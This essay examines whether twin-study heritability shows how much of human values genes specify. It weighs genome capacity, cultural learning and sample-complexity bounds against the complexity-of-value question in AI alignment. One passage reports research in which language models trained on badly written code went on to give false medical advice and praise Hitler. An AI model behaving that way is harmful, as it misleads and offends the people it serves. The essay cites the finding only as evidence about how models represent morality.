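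Identical twins match on all 100 bits, so they correlate at 1. Fraternal twins get any given bit from the same parent half the time, so they correlate at 0.5. For values in this population, the usual formulas give a heritability of A = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, or 100%, and a shared-environment effect of C = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.

The other 999,900 bits could come from genes that everyone carries, in which case a child raised on a desert island would still develop them. Or society could teach them to every child, in which case the child on the island would have none of them. The twin correlations are the same in both cases, because bits that everyone shares don't affect them, even though genes specify the whole string in the first case and only 0.01% of it in the second.

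People can just as easily mistake zero heritability for evidence that genes contribute little to human values. Suppose that children get the 100 varying bits from their parents' teaching instead. Identical and fraternal twins then both match on all 100 bits, so the heritability is zero. But if genes that everyone shares specify the other 999,900 bits, genes still specify 99.99% of each person's values.

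| Source of the 999,900 shared bits | Source of the 100 varying bits | rMZ | rDZ | Heritability | Share of the bits that genes specify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal genes | Genes | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Society | Genes | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Universal genes | Parents' teaching | 1 | 1 | 0% | 99.99% |
| Society | Parents' teaching | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Heritability concerns the extra information needed to describe a second person's values once the first person's are known, which in the example is at most 100 bits. The alignment debate is about the information needed to describe the first person's values, which in the example is a million bits.

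The example simplifies in two ways. Real values probably aren't a list of unrelated items. A short rule such as "treat people as you would like them to treat you" can settle thousands of judgements, so the generator could be much shorter than the list it produces. Genes and culture also don't contribute separate blocks of bits, because learning depends on innate abilities. Both points make it harder to say what share comes from genes, but they don't make the twin correlations more informative about that share.

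### What the genome has room for

Several people in the debate have tried to put an upper limit on the size of the innate part of the generator. A commenter on *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises the argument: because the genome is small, the generators of human values that can't be learned from the environment should amount to no more than tens or hundreds of things about as complicated as a fuzzy face detector. The commenter asks whether this is compatible with the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values have no short description. The two claims can both be true if most of the complexity is learned, because the argument limits only the part that can't be.

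The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, round this to the order of a billion. They estimate that specifying the cortex, which has about 10 billion neurons, connection by connection would take at least 10^15 bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could hold up to 200 million bits, more than enough for a full table of the possible connections between its 302 neurons, which takes about 90,000.

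So genes can't list the connections in a human cortex and must instead provide rules for making them. This is a sound argument against a fully hard-coded brain, which Miller didn't believe in either. It has much less bearing on values, since a short set of rules can build something elaborate, such as a spider's ability to spin a web without being taught.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a narrow channel. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with about 98% accuracy. They then trained a second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, to act as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and returned the strength of the connection between them. A large network built entirely from these outputs recognised 94% of digits before it had seen any examples, whereas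 guessing would give 10%. With a "genome" about a thousand times smaller than the network, it recognised 79%.

Starting from the compressed digit network didn't help with learning pictures of clothes, and may have slowed it. When the tasks were more complex, compression did help networks learn new ones. Shuvaev and colleagues don't offer their method as a realistic model of how brains develop, but it shows that a short description can encode a lot of innate skill.

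The million-bit string in the example would also fit in the genome, taking up about a thousandth of its billion bits. Even if only 1% of the genome affected the brain's wiring, there would be room for ten such strings. Genome size would force values to be learned only if their shortest description ran to many millions or billions of bits, and nobody has measured that length.

Byrnes guesses that it would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to describe the innate reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes and wants. At 50 characters, or 400 bits, a line, 5,000 lines come to 2 million bits. A million lines come to 400 million bits, which would fit in the genome, but a billion lines come to 400 billion, which would not. So only the upper part of his range for adult values is too large for the genome to specify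 most of the detail.

His better reason is that the list contains specific things he likes, such as Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and there are obviously no genes for liking Dani. Genes for taste and for a sense of beauty may contribute to these preferences, and so may memories, such as a first kiss by the river. But Miller is talking about fear, jealousy and care for one's children, which are few and general. The disagreement over the generator's size is partly about which of these lists the word "values" refers to.

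### How culture could supply the content

In 2023 the neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a mechanism by which culture could supply much of the longer list and some of the shorter one. He calls the proposal speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Millidge starts from the fact that hunger, thirst and pain produce strong rewards. Most people in rich countries meet those needs easily, so the innate rewards give them little guidance for most of the day. He thinks a learned model of the world guides them instead. The brain builds this model by learning to predict what it will see and hear, much as a language model learns to predict text. Other people talk constantly about what is good, shameful, brave or fair, so the brain forms clear concepts of these things. Parents and friends approve when a child acts in line with these concepts, and the child comes to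 find the concepts rewarding. When nothing more urgent is going on, people work out what they should do from what they have absorbed.

On this account, most of the content of values comes from the surrounding culture, and the innate part is a few strong drives plus a way of attaching reward to concepts. This would explain why people who hold one opinion of a political camp often hold the others, even when the opinions have no logical connection. They hear the opinions together, so the concepts end up close together in the brain's model, and approval of one spreads to the next. It would also explain why a conversation or a book can change people's values.

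Jacob Cannell applied the same kind of reasoning to the fear of death in his exchange with Miller. He thinks people learn from others that they will die, and find this frightening because they already want to be able to act and affect the world. On this account, a general innate drive and a taught fact produce a strong and nearly universal fear, which twin studies couldn't distinguish from an inherited fear of death.

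Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, set out the learning processes more carefully. They distinguish things people want for their own sake from things people want only as a means, and ask how culture can add to the first group. They assume that some ends are innate and the same in every culture, including food, water, sexual partners and the avoidance of pain, along with some social and intellectual motives. People acquire other ends in two ways.

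In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something good. Researchers showed rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar water. They later paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats sick, so the sugar water lost its appeal. When the rats could press a lever to get the cue alone, they still pressed it repeatedly. They no longer wanted the sugar water, so they must have come to want the cue itself.

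The other is imitation. Children aged 3 to 5 did a task in which correct answers earned a plastic disc, but the discs didn't improve their performance until the children had seen others receive discs for a task. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children had inferred that their peers wanted discs, and so came to want them too.

They apply both processes to serfs in medieval France. A serf whose lord punished disobedience would come to value obedience in its own right, and so would one who only heard stories about the punishments or saw other serfs obeying. People imitate those they see as similar to themselves, so serfs probably copied other serfs more than nobles, even though nobles had higher status. When the Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants could bargain harder with their landlords, and according to some historians they began to want freedom and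 autonomy.

The plastic discs are good evidence that people can acquire an end by watching others, but wanting a disc for an afternoon is very different from a lifelong commitment to obedience. The serfs illustrate the idea but don't test it. Rigoli and Lennon also assume that innate ends don't differ between cultures, so their framework attributes every cultural difference in ends to learning. They show how culture could determine a large part of the value generator, but they don't measure how large that part is.

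This is consistent with the twin results. Suppose every child in a kindergarten comes to want plastic discs, and some want them more because they are genetically more inclined to copy their peers. Twin researchers would find that the desire for discs was heritable, even though no child there would want one without the other children.

As a rough estimate, a person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 146 million words. At 10 bits a word, that is about 1.5 billion bits, roughly as much information as the genome contains. Most of those words, like most of the genome, have nothing to do with values. So either language or the genome has enough capacity to have supplied most of the content of human values.

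### Whether simple rewards keep values simple

Even if experience supplies the detail, the innate part could still keep values simple, a possibility debated in 2026. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people can align an AI system with human values only because evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels.

The argument uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning someone's goals by watching what they do:

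m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations that are enough, and k is the number of separate features that the person cares about. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the person looks, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Features the person cares about | Looking about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | Looking about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) |
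| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 21 billion |

Learning human values from behaviour looks hopeless with 1,000 features, but with 10 it takes about 200 times fewer demonstrations. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so a learner might manage with fewer.

One commenter cited experiments on language models as support. Some models trained on badly written code also give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and researchers can often control this behaviour by adjusting one or a few directions in the network's internal activity. The commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

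Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", and that nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction works because the rest of the network already encodes what elephants are. Likewise, a model can have a single direction running from evil to good and still have needed an enormous amount of text to learn what good and evil mean. So a concept can have few dimensions without having a short description, and k in the formula counts only dimensions.

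The first commenter conceded part of this but thought there must still be an upper limit. Some of these models have 8 billion parameters and fit into 8 gigabytes, which hold everything the models know, so a decent approximation of human goodness takes less than that. This limit is real but very loose, because 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, about ten times the information in the whole genome.

The objection that matters most for the generator concerns the link between rewards and values. An AI system with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from complicated data. In the same way, a brain with simple rewards can learn complicated values, because what it learns depends on its experience as well as on the rewards. The length of the values is therefore limited only by the combined length of the reward function, the learning process and the experience:

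length of values ≤ length of rewards + length of learning process + length of experience

If Byrnes is right that the reward circuitry takes thousands of lines, the first term might be about 2 million bits. The last term could be a thousand times larger, based on the rough estimate for language alone. So human values could take few or many bits to describe, even if the reward function and genome are short.

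The formula for the limit needs a restriction on computing power. With unlimited computation, a few bits describing the laws of physics would in principle be enough to work out the whole history of the world, including everyone's experience and values. No designer could use that description, so description length is a useful measure only if someone could run the decompression.

The same commenter thought that human values are not particularly simple, though they clearly don't take up the whole brain. Any good learning algorithm favours simple solutions, which would somewhat limit the complexity of our values even without a narrow genetic channel. This is the most reasonable position in the exchange, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

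### What heritability does show about the generator

In most twin studies, identical twins are more alike in their attitudes than fraternal twins. They would not be if everyone had the same innate reward circuits and only experience made people differ. Genes can therefore shift even abstract attitudes, such as how much a person values obedience or tradition. This rules out some accounts of the generator, including any version of shard theory with no genetic differences in rewards or learning.

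Twin studies don't show how genes influence values. Genes may affect a person's innate rewards, as in Byrnes's example of Alice, or how fast different brain regions learn, or how other people treat someone because of their looks. Each of these would raise the correlation between identical twins, and each would require a different value generator.

Heritability can also be expressed in bits. If scores on an attitude follow a bell curve and genetic differences account for a fraction h² of the variance, then complete knowledge of the genetic part provides

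½ × log₂(1 / (1 − h²))

bits of information about a person's score. For a heritability of 0.4, this is about 0.37 bits, which is less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a heritability of 0.8, it is about 1.2 bits. A hundred independent attitudes, each 40% heritable, would give 37 bits. These figures measure what genes reveal about someone's position relative to other people, and they take the population's average and spread as already known.

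Some of Miller's proposals for AI systems need only that kind of information. He suggests that a system could make a first guess at a person's values from their genome or their relatives' values. Heritability is the right statistic for judging how accurate that guess would be. In the wallet example, where heritability is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 10 points, a perfect genetic prediction would reduce the typical error from 10 points to about 7.7. One commenter doubted that this would matter much, since a few megabytes of someone's social media posts might reveal more. The system would also have to learn from another source whether the person came from the lenient society or the strict one, whose averages are 20 points apart.
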